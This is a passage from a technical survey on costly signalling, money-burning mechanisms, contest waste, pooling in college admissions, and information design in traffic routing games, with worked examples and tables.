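which falls from one half for the lowest types to one third for the highest. The total amount wasted nevertheless rises, from 0.67 to 0.83 times the value of one prize, because there is twice as much to win.

Frankel and Kartik prove that both effects hold for every type of every candidate, even if the candidates differ in their costs, how much they value a prize and the distributions of their types. If the number of prizes is fixed and the candidates are alike, then as more candidates compete, each one's expected spending shrinks towards zero, but the total approaches the full value of the prizes, so waste approaches 100 per cent.

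The most able candidates account for nearly all of this spending. With 100 candidates, uniform types and a strain of $1/\theta$, a candidate of type 0.99 wins 37 per cent of the time and spends almost 37 per cent of the prize's value. A candidate of type 0.9 has about one chance in 34,000 of winning and spends almost nothing.

Waste is complete only if every lower type's chance of winning becomes negligible compared with the candidate's own. This doesn't happen if the number of prizes grows with the field. Suppose half of a very large field wins. Every type above 0.5 is then almost certain of a prize and has to spend only enough to deter type 0.5, so type 0.75 wastes two thirds of her reward and the highest type wastes half.

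Waste also stays at one half in the matching market of Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela, however large the market is. Frankel and Kartik attribute this to the fact that a person who signals to win a better partner burns her own gain from the match, but the partner gains too.

### Winning in proportion to effort

A different kind of contest leaves more to chance. In the model that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, a contestant who exerts effort $x_i$ wins with probability $x_i/\sum_j x_j$, like someone who buys lottery tickets. Let the prize be worth $s$ and let effort cost $x_i^\gamma$, with $\gamma \ge 1$. If each of the other $N-1$ contestants exerts effort $x$, a contestant does best to exert $x$ too when

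$$\frac{s\,(N-1)}{N^2 x} = \gamma\,x^{\gamma-1}.$$

The left side is her gain from a little more effort and the right side is its cost. Multiplying both sides by $Nx/(\gamma s)$ gives the share of the prize that the contestants burn together:

$$\frac{N x^\gamma}{s} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With linear costs, $N$ contestants burn $(N-1)/N$ of the prize. With quadratic costs they burn half as much, so the loss is never more than half of the prize, however many contestants there are.

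Greater cost convexity can save resources in a Tullock contest, which rewards effort itself. Tullock's rule converts effort into a chance of winning at a fixed rate, so steeper costs discourage effort. A signalling tournament rewards what effort reveals, and observers accept a lower score on a harder test as evidence of the same ability. Frankel and Kartik's theorem shows that the difficulty of the action is irrelevant in such a tournament, so making effort costlier does not save resources, at least when costs are multiplicative.

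Network engineers use Tullock's rule to divide capacity. Each user pays a bid to the network's manager and receives capacity in proportion to it. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, showed that the users obtain at least three quarters of the maximum total value. They count the payments as transfers and assume that valuations are concave, meaning that each additional unit of capacity is worth no more to a user than the previous one.

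A simple case attains the bound. One large user values the whole capacity at 1, and each of many tiny users values it at $a < 1$. If the bids total $P$, a user who values the capacity at $v$ and holds a share $x$ has no reason to change her bid when $v(1-x) = P$. Each tiny user holds almost nothing, so $P = a$. The large user's share is then $1-a$, and the tiny users hold the rest. The value of the allocation is $(1-a) + a^2$, against an optimum of 1. Burning the bids would remove a further $a$ and leave $(1-a)^2$.

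| Crowd's value for the capacity, $a$ | Share of optimum if the manager receives the bids | Share of optimum if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 1% |

The two measures have different worst cases. With transfers, the only loss comes from capacity going to the wrong users, and it is small if they value the capacity almost as much as the right ones. With burned bids, close rivals are the worst case because they compete hardest.

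Private information weakens the guarantee for transfers. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015), in *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*, prove that with subadditive valuations every Bayes–Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal welfare. Their proof adds the bids back, as the smoothness proof does. But they find that no constant guarantee holds for concave valuations of several resources. In their example, one user needs equal amounts of all $m$ resources, and a rival wants a single resource that the first user cannot identify. With 100 resources, welfare is 18 per cent of the optimum, even though every payment is a transfer.

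### Rationing without money

If payments are lost, a planner may do better to use fewer of them. *Multi-Parameter Mechanisms for Consumer Surplus Maximization* (2024) notes that welfare offices can ration benefits through long application forms or queues, and the time applicants spend on them benefits nobody. In 2008, Hartline and Roughgarden asked which rules maximise the residual surplus in such cases, a problem they call money burning.

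Suppose two people value an object at 0.8 and 0.6. If the payment is burned, a second-price auction gives the object to the first person, who pays 0.6, so the net value is 0.2. Assigning the object by coin toss burns nothing and yields 0.7 on average. The auction does better only if the higher value is more than three times the lower one.

The same problem can arise when the payments are real money. Hartline and Roughgarden point out that a cartel of bidders who cannot pay one another has this problem, because the cartel loses whatever its members pay the auctioneer. Whether a payment is a transfer therefore depends partly on whose welfare counts.

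To find the optimal mechanism, let $x(v)$ be the chance that a person with value $v$ receives the object. If she has no reason to misreport her value, her expected payoff rises with $v$ at the rate $x(v)$. Starting from zero and averaging over the distribution of values gives

$$E[u] = \int x(t)\,\big(1-F(t)\big)\,dt = E\left[x(v)\,\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}\right].$$

Giving type $t$ a better chance benefits everyone with a higher value, because they could always claim to be type $t$. The planner therefore wants to give the object to people for whom $(1-F)/f$ is large. But $x(v)$ cannot fall as $v$ rises, because people would then understate their values.

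For uniform values, $(1-F)/f$ is $1-v$, which is highest for those who want the object least. The planner cannot favour them, so the best she can do is ignore values and hold a free lottery, which leaves an average surplus of 0.5. With ten people, that is 55 per cent of the full surplus, while the all-pay auction with burned bids leaves 10 per cent.

A free lottery is optimal whenever the hazard rate, $f/(1-F)$, never falls as the value rises. If it never rises, some people are likely to value the object far more than others, and a second-price auction is optimal. For example, let the probability that a value exceeds $v$ be $1/(1+v)^2$. With two people, the average surplus after payments is 1 under the lottery and $4/3$ under the auction, out of a possible $5/3$. If the hazard rate rises over some values and falls over others, the optimal mechanism groups some values into tiers, ranks people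 by tier and draws lots within each.

By revenue equivalence, an all-pay version of the optimal mechanism performs equally well. Hartline and Roughgarden suggest it for computer networks. Each sender would attach proof of a demanding computation to her data. The network would forward data backed by enough computation and drop the rest, without a separate round of bidding.

### The logarithmic bound

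How much does a planner lose by having to burn payments? Hartline and Roughgarden consider $k$ identical units and $n$ people who each want one. The full surplus $V^*$ is the sum of the $k$ highest values, which an auction with transfers can achieve. They prove that some money-burning mechanism leaves, for every list of values, an expected residual surplus of at least

$$\frac{V^*}{2\,\big(1+\log_2(n/k)\big)}$$

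when $n$ and $k$ are powers of 2. For other numbers only the constant changes. No mechanism can guarantee more than a constant multiple of $1/(1+\log(n/k))$ of the full surplus.

The mechanism randomly chooses how many people to admit to a lottery from the sizes $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and so on, up to $n$. The people with the highest values enter, and each winner burns an amount equal to the highest value among those not admitted. A small lottery does well when a few people have much higher values than the rest, and a large one when many values are similar.

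For a single object, one can find the exact constant. Let $H(n) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$. With probability $1/H(n)$, the mechanism holds a free lottery among all $n$ people. For each $j$ from 1 to $n-1$, with probability $1/((j+1)H(n))$, it instead holds a lottery among the $j$ people with the highest values and charges the winner the $(j+1)$th-highest value. The expected residual surplus is exactly $v_1/H(n)$, where $v_1$ is the highest value, because all the other values cancel out. With two people, this means a free lottery two thirds of the time and a second-price auction one third of the time, which Hartline and Roughgarden use to guarantee two thirds of the higher value.

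No mechanism can guarantee more than $1/H(n)$ of the full surplus. Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Because the hazard rate is constant, every mechanism that always allocates the object, whether by lottery or auction, leaves an average surplus of at most 1. The highest of $n$ values averages $H(n)$, so with 100 people the planner keeps at most about 19 per cent of the full surplus.

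Hartline and Roughgarden call the loss from using burned payments instead of transfers relatively modest. That is true compared with using no payments at all, since a free lottery can guarantee only $k/n$ of the full surplus, or 1 per cent for one object and 100 people. But the 81 per cent loss in the exponential example is large by the standards of the price of anarchy, and it is unavoidable because the free lottery is already the best mechanism without transfers.

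### Several goods, better predictions and trade

*Multidimensional Bayesian Utility Maximization* (2024) extended the logarithmic bound to different goods, for buyers who each want one good and whose values all come from the same distribution. In its mechanism, each buyer names her favourite good, and each good is then allocated separately among the buyers who named it. Tomer Ezra proved in 2026 that the factor $H(n)$ is exact for $n$ people with any non-negative valuations over a finite set of outcomes.

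Goldner, Lundy and Tsilivis (2026), in *A Constant-Factor Approximation to Multidimensional Consumer Utility*, compare mechanisms with the highest residual surplus that any mechanism can achieve, instead of with the full surplus. For buyers who each want one of several goods, with independent values, they offer each buyer either a price for each good or a free chance of getting it. Each buyer picks her favourite option, and a lottery settles conflicts between buyers. This achieves at least about 17 per cent of the best possible residual surplus, and at least about 31 per cent if all values have the same distribution. These shares do not shrink as the number of buyers grows, so the logarithmic loss comes from using the full surplus as the benchmark, not from using simple mechanisms.

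A planner who knows in advance who has the highest value can avoid the logarithmic loss and secure a constant share of the full surplus. Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis (2026) show this in *Knowing Who, Not How Much* for people who arrive one at a time in random order. Knowing only how high that value is does not improve the logarithmic bound, because the planner must still make people burn something to find out who has it. If the prediction of who has the highest value is wrong, their mechanism still guarantees a constant share of the best lottery's surplus. The proven constants can be tiny, however. For the basic mechanism without predictions, the guarantee is about 0.06 per cent of the best lottery's surplus.

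Burning money can help even people who are able to pay each other. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a buyer and a seller with private values, under rules that make honesty each trader's best strategy whatever the other does. Rules that destroy part of the buyer's payment can leave the traders better off than rules that pass all of it to the seller, and this advantage has no upper limit. But even with burning, no such rules can guarantee the traders a fixed share of the gains an all-knowing planner could achieve. This remains true if one counts the burned money as part of their gains, so the burning alone does not explain the shortfall.

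## When the information is worth its cost

The waste ratio compares a signaller with someone who can prove her type at no cost. Nobody can do that, so Frankel and Kartik also compare the separating equilibrium with a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody signals and employers learn nothing. In Spence's example, pooling always has higher welfare because revealing workers' ability does not increase output. Signalling can be worth its cost only if somebody uses the information to make a better decision.

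### Firms that invest in their workers

In Frankel and Kartik's labour market, several firms see a worker's signal and offer her a wage. She takes the highest offer, and the firm that hires her then decides how much to invest in her work, for example in equipment. If her type is $\theta$ and the firm invests $x$, its profit before paying her is

$$\alpha\theta x^\gamma - x, \qquad \alpha > 0,\; 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

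Investment has diminishing returns but is more productive with an abler worker. A firm that expects a worker's type to be $\hat\theta$ maximizes its expected profit by investing $(\alpha\gamma\hat\theta)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. This profit, before wages, is $s\hat\theta^\beta$, where $\beta = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $s$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Competition between firms raises the wage to this amount, so the worker receives the full value of what firms learn about her.

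For example, let $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 2$, so that $\beta = 2$ and the best investment is $\hat\theta^2$. Half of the workers are of type 1 and half of type 3. Firms that can tell them apart invest 1 in type 1 and 9 in type 3, and earn 5 per worker on average before wages. Firms that cannot tell them apart invest 4 in everybody. They break even on type 1 and earn 8 on type 3, an average of 4. The information is worth 1 per worker because it stops firms from investing too much in type 1 and too little in type 3.

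Frankel and Kartik define the gross separation value (GSV) as expected welfare if firms knew every type at no cost, the net separation value (NSV) as what remains after signalling costs, and the pooling value (PV) as welfare when firms invest for the average type:

$$\text{GSV} = s\,E[\theta^\beta], \qquad \text{NSV} = \text{GSV} - E[C], \qquad \text{PV} = s\,(E[\theta])^\beta.$$

In an isoelastic environment every type burns a share $\beta/(\beta+\sigma)$ of its reward, so NSV is $\sigma/(\beta+\sigma)$ times GSV. Separation therefore beats pooling when

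$$\frac{\sigma}{\beta+\sigma} > \frac{(E[\theta])^\beta}{E[\theta^\beta]}.$$

The left side is the share of the gross value that remains after signalling, and the right side is the share that firms can achieve without information. Signalling is therefore worthwhile if it wastes a smaller share of the gross value than pooling forgoes.

A higher strain elasticity $\sigma$ favours separation because it reduces waste. Greater differences between workers also favour separation, because they make information more valuable without changing the waste ratio. When $\beta = 2$, the condition depends only on the waste ratio $W$ and the coefficient of variation of types, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Separation wins if

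$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}\right)^2 > \frac{2}{\sigma} = \frac{W}{1-W}.$$

For signalling to be worthwhile, the coefficient of variation of types must exceed $1/3$ when the waste ratio is 10 per cent, 1 when it is 50 per cent, and 3 when it is 90 per cent. Depending on how much types vary, signalling can therefore be worthwhile even if it wastes nine tenths of the reward, or harmful even if it wastes only one tenth. If types are uniform between 0 and some maximum, their coefficient of variation is about 0.58, and separation is worthwhile only if the waste ratio is below 25 per cent.

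### Steeper rewards raise both the waste and the value

Abilities may be much more unequal than a uniform distribution allows. Suppose the logarithm of a worker's type follows a normal distribution with variance $\nu^2$. Pooling then achieves a share $\exp(-\nu^2\beta(\beta-1)/2)$ of the gross value, and separation wins if

$$\nu^2 > \frac{2\ln(1+\beta/\sigma)}{\beta(\beta-1)}.$$

At $\beta = \sigma = 2$, the threshold is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. At this threshold, a worker one standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale is about 2.3 times as able as the median worker.

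A higher $\beta$ has two opposing effects. A 1 per cent rise in a worker's perceived type leads a firm to invest $\beta$ per cent more in her. When $\beta$ is high, firms lose more by investing in every worker as if she were average, so information is more valuable. But wages also rise more steeply with perceived type, which makes imitation more tempting and signalling more wasteful. The table shows both effects for $\sigma = 2$ and $\nu^2 = 1$.

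| $\beta$ | Waste ratio | Share of gross value left after signalling | Share achieved by pooling | Variance above which separation wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43% | 57% | 69% | 1.49 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 37% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 5% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 67% | 33% | 0.2% | 0.18 |

With other distributions, the extra waste can outweigh the extra value at first. If types are uniform between 0 and 1 and $\sigma = 1$, raising $\beta$ from just above 1 to 2 lowers welfare under separation from 50 to 44 per cent of welfare under pooling. At $\beta = 6$, the figure is 131 per cent.

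Once separation has overtaken pooling, a further rise in $\beta$ cannot reverse the ranking. The logarithm of NSV/PV is convex in $\beta$ and negative at $\beta = 1$, where information is worthless. As $\beta$ increases from 1, the logarithm can therefore cross zero only once, and it keeps rising afterwards.

The comparison averages over types, and most workers may prefer the equilibrium with lower average welfare. With $\beta = \sigma = 2$, a worker of type $\theta$ keeps $s\theta^2/2$ under separation and earns $s(E[\theta])^2$ under pooling. She prefers separation only if her type is at least 1.41 times the average. In the log-normal case with $\nu^2 = 1$, only one worker in five does, although average welfare is 36 per cent higher under separation. If workers voted to abolish the signal, average welfare would fall by about a quarter.

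### Finding a partner

Information can also raise output by improving matches. *The Theory of Assortative Matching Based on Costly Signals* (Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela, 2009) studies men and women who signal their types and then pair off in order of their signals, highest with highest and so on down. If a man of type $x$ marries a woman of type $y$, each receives $xy$. If each side has one person of type 1 and one of type 3, matching like with like produces a total of $2(1+9) = 20$, while the opposite pairing produces $2(3+3) = 12$.

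Hoppe and colleagues use revenue equivalence to calculate how much people spend on signals. On average over all possible types, men's signalling costs equal the harm they do to one another by taking better partners. Suppose there are three men and three women, with types 1, 2 and 3 on each side. Without the top man, the other two would each move up one place and their combined payoff would rise from $1+4$ to $2+6$, so he does them 3 units of harm. The middle man does 1 unit of harm to the lowest man, who harms nobody. The total harm is 4, or 29 per cent of the men's combined payoff of 14 before signalling. For types 1 to 10 the share is 43 per cent, and for types 1 to 100 it is 49 per cent. Hoppe and colleagues prove that expected signalling costs never exceed half of expected output, which is the share that couples lose to signalling in a market with a continuum of people.

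If both sides of such a market have the same distribution of types, matching by signals produces $2E[x^2]$ per couple and leaves $E[x^2]$ after signalling. Random matching produces $2(E[x])^2$ and burns nothing. Matching by signals is therefore better when

$$E[x^2] > 2(E[x])^2,$$

which means that the coefficient of variation exceeds 1. This is also the condition in the labour market with $\beta = \sigma = 2$, where the gross value likewise depends on the square of a person's type and signalling burns half of it. If everybody already knows the types on one side, only the other side signals. Couples then burn a quarter of their output, and the threshold falls to $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58.

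The ranking of random matching and matching by signals can reverse in small markets. In one of Hoppe and colleagues' examples, the probability that a person's type is below $x$ is $x^{9/20}$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. The coefficient of variation is about 0.95, so random matching is better in a very large market. But matching by signals is better when there are equal numbers of men and women and fewer than ten couples. In a small market, a person's closest rival may be far behind, so competition wastes a smaller share of output. Whatever the size of the market, random matching is at least as good if neither side's hazard rate ever falls, and matching by signals is at least as good if neither side's hazard rate ever rises.

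People may keep signalling even when nearly all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. In a very large market with types uniform between 0 and 1, a person of type $x$ is left with $x^2/2$ after signalling but would expect $x/2$ from random matching, so everyone below the very top would gain if signalling ended. But a person who stopped alone would get the lowest-type partner and a payoff of zero.

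The two sides' interests can also conflict. If the men's hazard rate rises and the women's falls, men as a group do better under random matching and women do better under matching by signals. Hoppe and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that policies to curb wasteful signalling raise welfare. Governments have tried such policies for centuries, from English laws on dress in the 1300s to India's ban on dowries in 1961.

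### Partial pooling in college admissions

For countries that admit students by exam rank, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, propose keeping the exam but giving every student within a range of ranks the same score and assigning the corresponding college places by lottery. Weaker students in the range get better places on average. Stronger students get worse places on average but can prepare less. The strongest student in the range has the most to lose, so if she gains from this pooling, no student loses.

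Let $x$ be a student's ability, measured so that the cost of reaching a given score is proportional to $1/x$. Let $y(x)$ be the value of the place she would get without pooling, and $F$ the distribution of ability. Pooling abilities from $x_1$ to $x_2$ leaves no student worse off if and only if

$$\frac{\int_{x_1}^{x_2} y(x)\,dF(x)}{F(x_2)-F(x_1)} \;\ge\; \frac{\int_{x_1}^{x_2} y(x)\,dx}{x_2-x_1}.$$

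The left side is the average value of a place in the lottery. The right side is the average value of the same places if abilities were spread evenly over the range. The condition is most likely to hold when students are concentrated near the top of the range, where they have many close rivals and compete hardest.

Suppose that the values of college places are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that $F(x) = x^2$, so that able students are common. The ablest student wins a place worth 1 but spends effort worth $2/3$ on preparation, which leaves her with $1/3$. A lottery for all places would give her $1/2$ on average without any preparation. She would prefer the lottery, and so would every other student. If instead $F(x) = \sqrt{x}$, able students are rare. The ablest student then spends effort worth only $1/3$, and the lottery would make the top quarter of students worse off.

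Krishna and colleagues used Turkish applicants' choices of schools, preparatory courses and exam retakes to estimate the distribution of ability, the value of places and the cost of preparation. They found that pooling about the lowest 52 per cent of scores would benefit all students. Even those above the pool would gain, because the students in it would have less reason to compete for better places. Pooling about 63 per cent would help the lowest-scoring students more, but leave those above the pool no better or worse off. The pooled students would stop preparing and gain 83 per cent on average, and average utility across all students would rise by 32 per cent.

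These gains come from a simulation that assumes students agree on the ranking of colleges, control their scores exactly and get no direct benefit from preparing. Krishna and colleagues also simulated a model with noisy scores and retakes, in which pooling still helped students at every starting level. The 32 per cent figure assumes that a given place is equally valuable to every student, so it leaves out any benefit to society from sending abler students to better colleges. Pooling only the students at the bottom still sorts those at the top, but some of this benefit could be lost among the pooled students.

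A laboratory experiment with 602 participants gave similar results. Participants chose how much to spend on virtual study materials, and pooling raised their total payoff by 18.9 per cent, close to the predicted 20 per cent. Payoffs fell by 1.7 per cent among those with abilities above the pooled range, because some of the least able in this group chose the lottery over a better guaranteed place. The experiment supports the predictions about individual choices, but it did not test whether competition between students would produce the admission thresholds, because the experimenters fixed them in advance.

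The pool's position and size can matter a great deal. *The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026) models a Korean reform in which students use their scores to qualify for a lottery for preferred places. A lottery open to everyone removes the reward for competitive spending, but a small move towards one can at first intensify competition.

### Comparing signalling with a real alternative

Whether signalling looks wasteful depends on the alternative. In the log-normal labour market with $\beta = \sigma = 2$ and $\nu^2 = 1$, signalling halves welfare compared with free revelation but raises it by 36 per cent compared with pooling. The halving measures the cost of proving ability, but the 36 per cent gain is the relevant figure for a government deciding whether to abolish the signal, provided that abolition would lead to pooling.

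Another feasible rule may do better than pooling. *What money can't buy* (Condorelli, 2012) studies the money-burning problem for objects of different quality. The best rule ranks people by their marginal contribution to the surplus that remains after subtracting the resources used in screening. This is a more demanding benchmark than pooling, but people must still use resources to reveal their types.

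A ban on signalling may also fail to end it. Krishna and colleagues cite a report that South Korean cram schools evaded a 10 p.m. closing time by moving into residential buildings or blacking out their windows. Pooling scores removes the reward for small improvements in rank within the pool, so it does not require inspectors.

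## Signalling schemes chosen by a planner

An exam authority that gives a range of ranks the same score is choosing how much colleges learn about students. Computer scientists study such choices as "signalling" or "information design". An informed planner decides what to tell players about an uncertain feature of their game, such as roadworks, to bring about a better equilibrium. In costly signalling, the loss is what a worker spends on a signal to raise her own wage. A planner usually wants to improve the players' total result, and her messages cost nothing, so any loss comes from what players do after hearing them, as when too many drivers take the same road.

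### Four kinds of scheme

The planner commits in advance to a rule for which messages to send in each state of the world. Players know the rule, so they can work out what a message implies. *The Power of Signaling and its Intrinsic Connection to the Price of Anarchy* (Nachbar and Xu, 2020) compares four classes of scheme, from weakest to strongest.

| Scheme | What the planner may do |
|---|---|
| Full information | Tell everybody the state |
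| Public | Send everybody the same message, which may reveal everything, something or nothing |
| Private | Recommend an action to each player separately, if she will want to follow it once she has seen it |
| Ex ante private | The same, but each player must decide whether to follow her recommendation before she sees it |

Each class includes the ones above it. Ex ante schemes are the strongest because, as in a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player who refuses the scheme must commit to one fixed action.

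Nachbar and Xu define the power of signalling as the lowest expected cost under a weaker class of signalling schemes divided by the lowest expected cost under a stronger class. They prove that this ratio never exceeds the highest price of anarchy among the underlying games, which are the games players would face if they knew the state.

The proof takes one line. Let state $\theta$ have probability $\lambda_\theta$, let $C(G_\theta)$ be the cost of the worst equilibrium when everybody knows the state, and let $C^*(G_\theta)$ be the optimal cost. If the price of anarchy is at most $r$ in every state, then

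$$\sum_\theta \lambda_\theta\, C(G_\theta) \;\le\; r\sum_\theta \lambda_\theta\, C^*(G_\theta) \;\le\; r \times (\text{expected cost of any scheme}).$$

The left side is the cost of full information. The last step holds because no message can make players do better than the optimum in each state. Every class of schemes includes full information, so the best scheme in a weaker class costs at most $r$ times as much as the best in a stronger one. Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015) had already proved this for public schemes in traffic networks, in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*.

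The theorem requires costs that are never negative and a planner who minimises their sum. A planner with another aim, such as sending drivers past her shop, could gain far more from choosing her messages than the price of anarchy implies. The proof does not use players' beliefs, so the bound holds even if they disagree about the probabilities, as long as the planner's own probabilities are correct. Disagreement does affect which recommendations players will follow, a problem that *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies.

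### When silence achieves the optimum

Nachbar and Xu show that no smaller bound is possible for any pair of classes. Their examples are variants of Pigou's network, where the price of anarchy is $4/3$ in the simplest case.

In the first example, half of the drivers live in a town and half in a village. A narrow road leads from the town to the city and takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of all drivers use it. The village has its own road to the city, which always takes an hour. Two lanes connect the village to the town. One takes no time and the other takes two hours, but only the planner knows which is which.

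If the planner tells everybody which lane is fast, the villagers take it and join the narrow road. All drivers then use that road and take an hour. If she says nothing, the villagers would have to choose a lane at random, which takes an hour on average, so they do better to use their own road. The townspeople then take half an hour and the villagers an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. This is the optimum, so saying nothing reduces the average time by the full factor of $4/3$.

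In the second example, all drivers start from the same place and choose among three roads. One always takes an hour. Of the other two, one takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it, and the other takes two hours. Each is equally likely to be the good one. Public messages don't help, because drivers who all have the same information crowd onto the good road until it takes an hour. But the planner can tell half of the drivers, chosen at random, which road is good. They take it and arrive in half an hour, while the others stay on the one-hour road because either alternative would take them 75 minutes on average.

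In a third example, with four roads, even private recommendations are useless, but an ex ante scheme reaches the optimum. The average times in hours are as follows.

| Example | Full information | Best public scheme | Best private scheme | Best ex ante scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town and village | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three roads | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Four roads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

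Gains from successive steps cannot multiply beyond the bound, because it also applies to the whole move from full information to ex ante schemes.

A similar theorem holds for games with non-negative payoffs, where the gain can be arbitrarily large. In a version of one of Nachbar and Xu's examples, two partners can earn 10 together. One will get 9 and the other 1, and each is equally likely to get the 9. If they learn in advance who will get 1, that partner does better to withdraw and earn 2, which leaves the other with 1. If they learn nothing, each expects 5 and stays, so they earn a total of 10 instead of 3.

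### A road with an uncertain delay

Information can also do harm when there are only two roads. Suppose a fraction $x$ of drivers use a risky road and a fraction $y$ use a safe one. The safe road takes $1 + y$ hours. The risky road takes $1 + x$ hours on good days, but on bad days, which are half of all days, roadworks make it take $B$ hours regardless of traffic.

Let $q$ be the probability that drivers assign to a bad day. When they use both roads, the expected times are equal:

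$$(1-q)(1+x) + qB = 2 - x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1-(B-1)q}{2-q}.$$

Everybody then takes $2 - x$ hours on average. If the formula for $x$ gives a negative number, nobody uses the risky road and everybody takes 2 hours.

With $B = 2$, the average time is $1 + 1/(2-q)$. Uninformed drivers have $q = 1/2$ and take 1.667 hours. Fully informed drivers take 1.5 hours on good days and 2 hours on bad days, or 1.75 on average. Telling drivers about the roadworks therefore increases the average time by 5 per cent.

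On bad days, informed drivers all avoid the risky road and crowd the safe one, although an extra driver on the risky road would delay nobody. Without information, a third of drivers use the risky road every day. This adds a little delay on good days, when an even split would be best, but avoids four times as much on bad days.

Partial disclosure cannot improve on silence here. Any public message splits the belief $q = 1/2$ into several beliefs that average to one half, and the expected time is the average of the times at those beliefs. Splitting the belief raises that average because $1 + 1/(2-q)$ is convex in $q$.

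With longer delays, silence loses its advantage:

| Risky road on a bad day | No information | Full information | Best public scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.667 | 1.750 | 1.667 (say nothing) |
| 2.25 hours | 1.750 | 1.750 | 1.737 (announce 55% of bad days) |
| 2.5 hours | 1.833 | 1.750 | 1.750 (announce every bad day) |

In the middle row, drivers abandon the risky road once they think a bad day is at least 80 per cent likely, and a higher probability has no further effect. The planner therefore tells drivers outright on some bad days that the day is bad. On all other days drivers hear nothing and infer that the chance of a bad day is 31 per cent, so some of them still use the risky road.

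The gains are small compared with what the theorem allows. With $B = 2$, the price of anarchy is 1 on good days and $8/7$ on bad days, so no scheme could cut the average time under full information by more than an eighth, and revealing nothing cuts it by about a twentieth.

Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, analyse a similar pair of roads on which revealing nothing is also best, with an average travel time of 1.83 against 1.86 under full information. They then assume that drivers will accept any route at most slightly slower than the fastest, and that the planner prepares for the worst traffic that could result. If times are in hours, revealing nothing remains best for tolerances up to about 1.7 minutes, partial disclosure up to about 5.3 minutes, and full disclosure from there to 6 minutes. A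 planner who overestimates drivers' tolerance may therefore reveal too much and slow them down.

### When is it safe to tell drivers everything?

In the two-road example, roadworks change how much traffic slows the risky road. If they only added a fixed delay, full information would be the best public scheme. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, report this result from their earlier work for affine delays on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side. On any other network, some combination of delays and probabilities makes full information suboptimal.

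They prove the same result when the number of drivers is uncertain. Suppose one road takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the population uses it, another always takes 50 minutes, and either everybody or only half of the population drives, with equal probability. Without a signal, all drivers use the first road, and the average time is 0.625 hours, counting people who stay at home as zero. If drivers know when traffic is heavy, a sixth of them switch on those days, and the average falls to 0.542 hours. Full information was also very often optimal in tests on real road networks, although these were not series-parallel. Cases where full information does harm may therefore be uncommon in practice.

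The network in Braess's paradox is not series-parallel. *On Information Controls* (2026) reinterprets the paradox's new road as an existing one that drivers have just discovered, so the discovery lengthens everyone's journey from 1.5 to 2 hours. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study cases where only some drivers learn about extra roads. They identify exactly which networks ensure that this knowledge never leaves the newly informed drivers worse off, a narrower class than the series-parallel networks.

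### Different advice for different drivers

With a fixed delay, public messages may achieve nothing. Suppose the safe road still takes $1 + y$ hours, but the risky road takes $\frac{1}{2} + x$ on good days and $\frac{3}{2} + x$ on bad ones. The average time is a linear function of drivers' beliefs, so it is 1.5 hours under every public scheme. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis show in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games* that full information and no information are equally good for roads of this kind, because informed drivers respond twice as strongly to the road's condition as they should. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) finds the same for affine delays when drivers use every route under both schemes.

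A planner who can advise drivers separately does better. In the optimum, $5/8$ of drivers take the risky road on good days and $3/8$ on bad days, for an average of 1.469 hours. The planner can achieve this by recommending the risky road to randomly chosen drivers in those proportions. A driver who receives this advice infers that a good day is more likely and expects to take 1.406 hours, or 1.469 if she switches. A driver sent to the safe road expects to take 1.531 hours, or 1.594 if she switches.

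This works only if the planner knows enough that drivers do not. If one road is faster by $\Delta$ hours on average and the difference has variance $\sigma^2$, drivers in this model will follow the optimal advice when

$$\sigma^2 + \Delta^2 \ge 2|\Delta|.$$

If the average difference is 6 minutes, the standard deviation must be at least 26 minutes. With less uncertainty, too many drivers would ignore advice to take the road that is usually slower. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) likewise finds that greater uncertainty makes the optimum easier to reach on two parallel roads.

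Drivers may also learn from experience. In simulations by Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, drivers who took the risky road discovered its condition, which weakened the planner's influence on their next journey. The planner's best policy was sometimes to promise full information for the second journey, so that nobody would take the risky road on the first just to learn its condition.

### Limits on computation and persuasion

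Even a planner who knows the state may be unable to find the best scheme. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, even with linear delays, it is NP-hard to find a public scheme that guarantees a total delay within a factor of $4/3 - \varepsilon$ of the minimum, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Always revealing the state guarantees a factor of $4/3$ without any calculation. For ex ante schemes with affine delays, *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (2020) gives a fast algorithm when all drivers have the same choices and proves the problem NP-hard otherwise.

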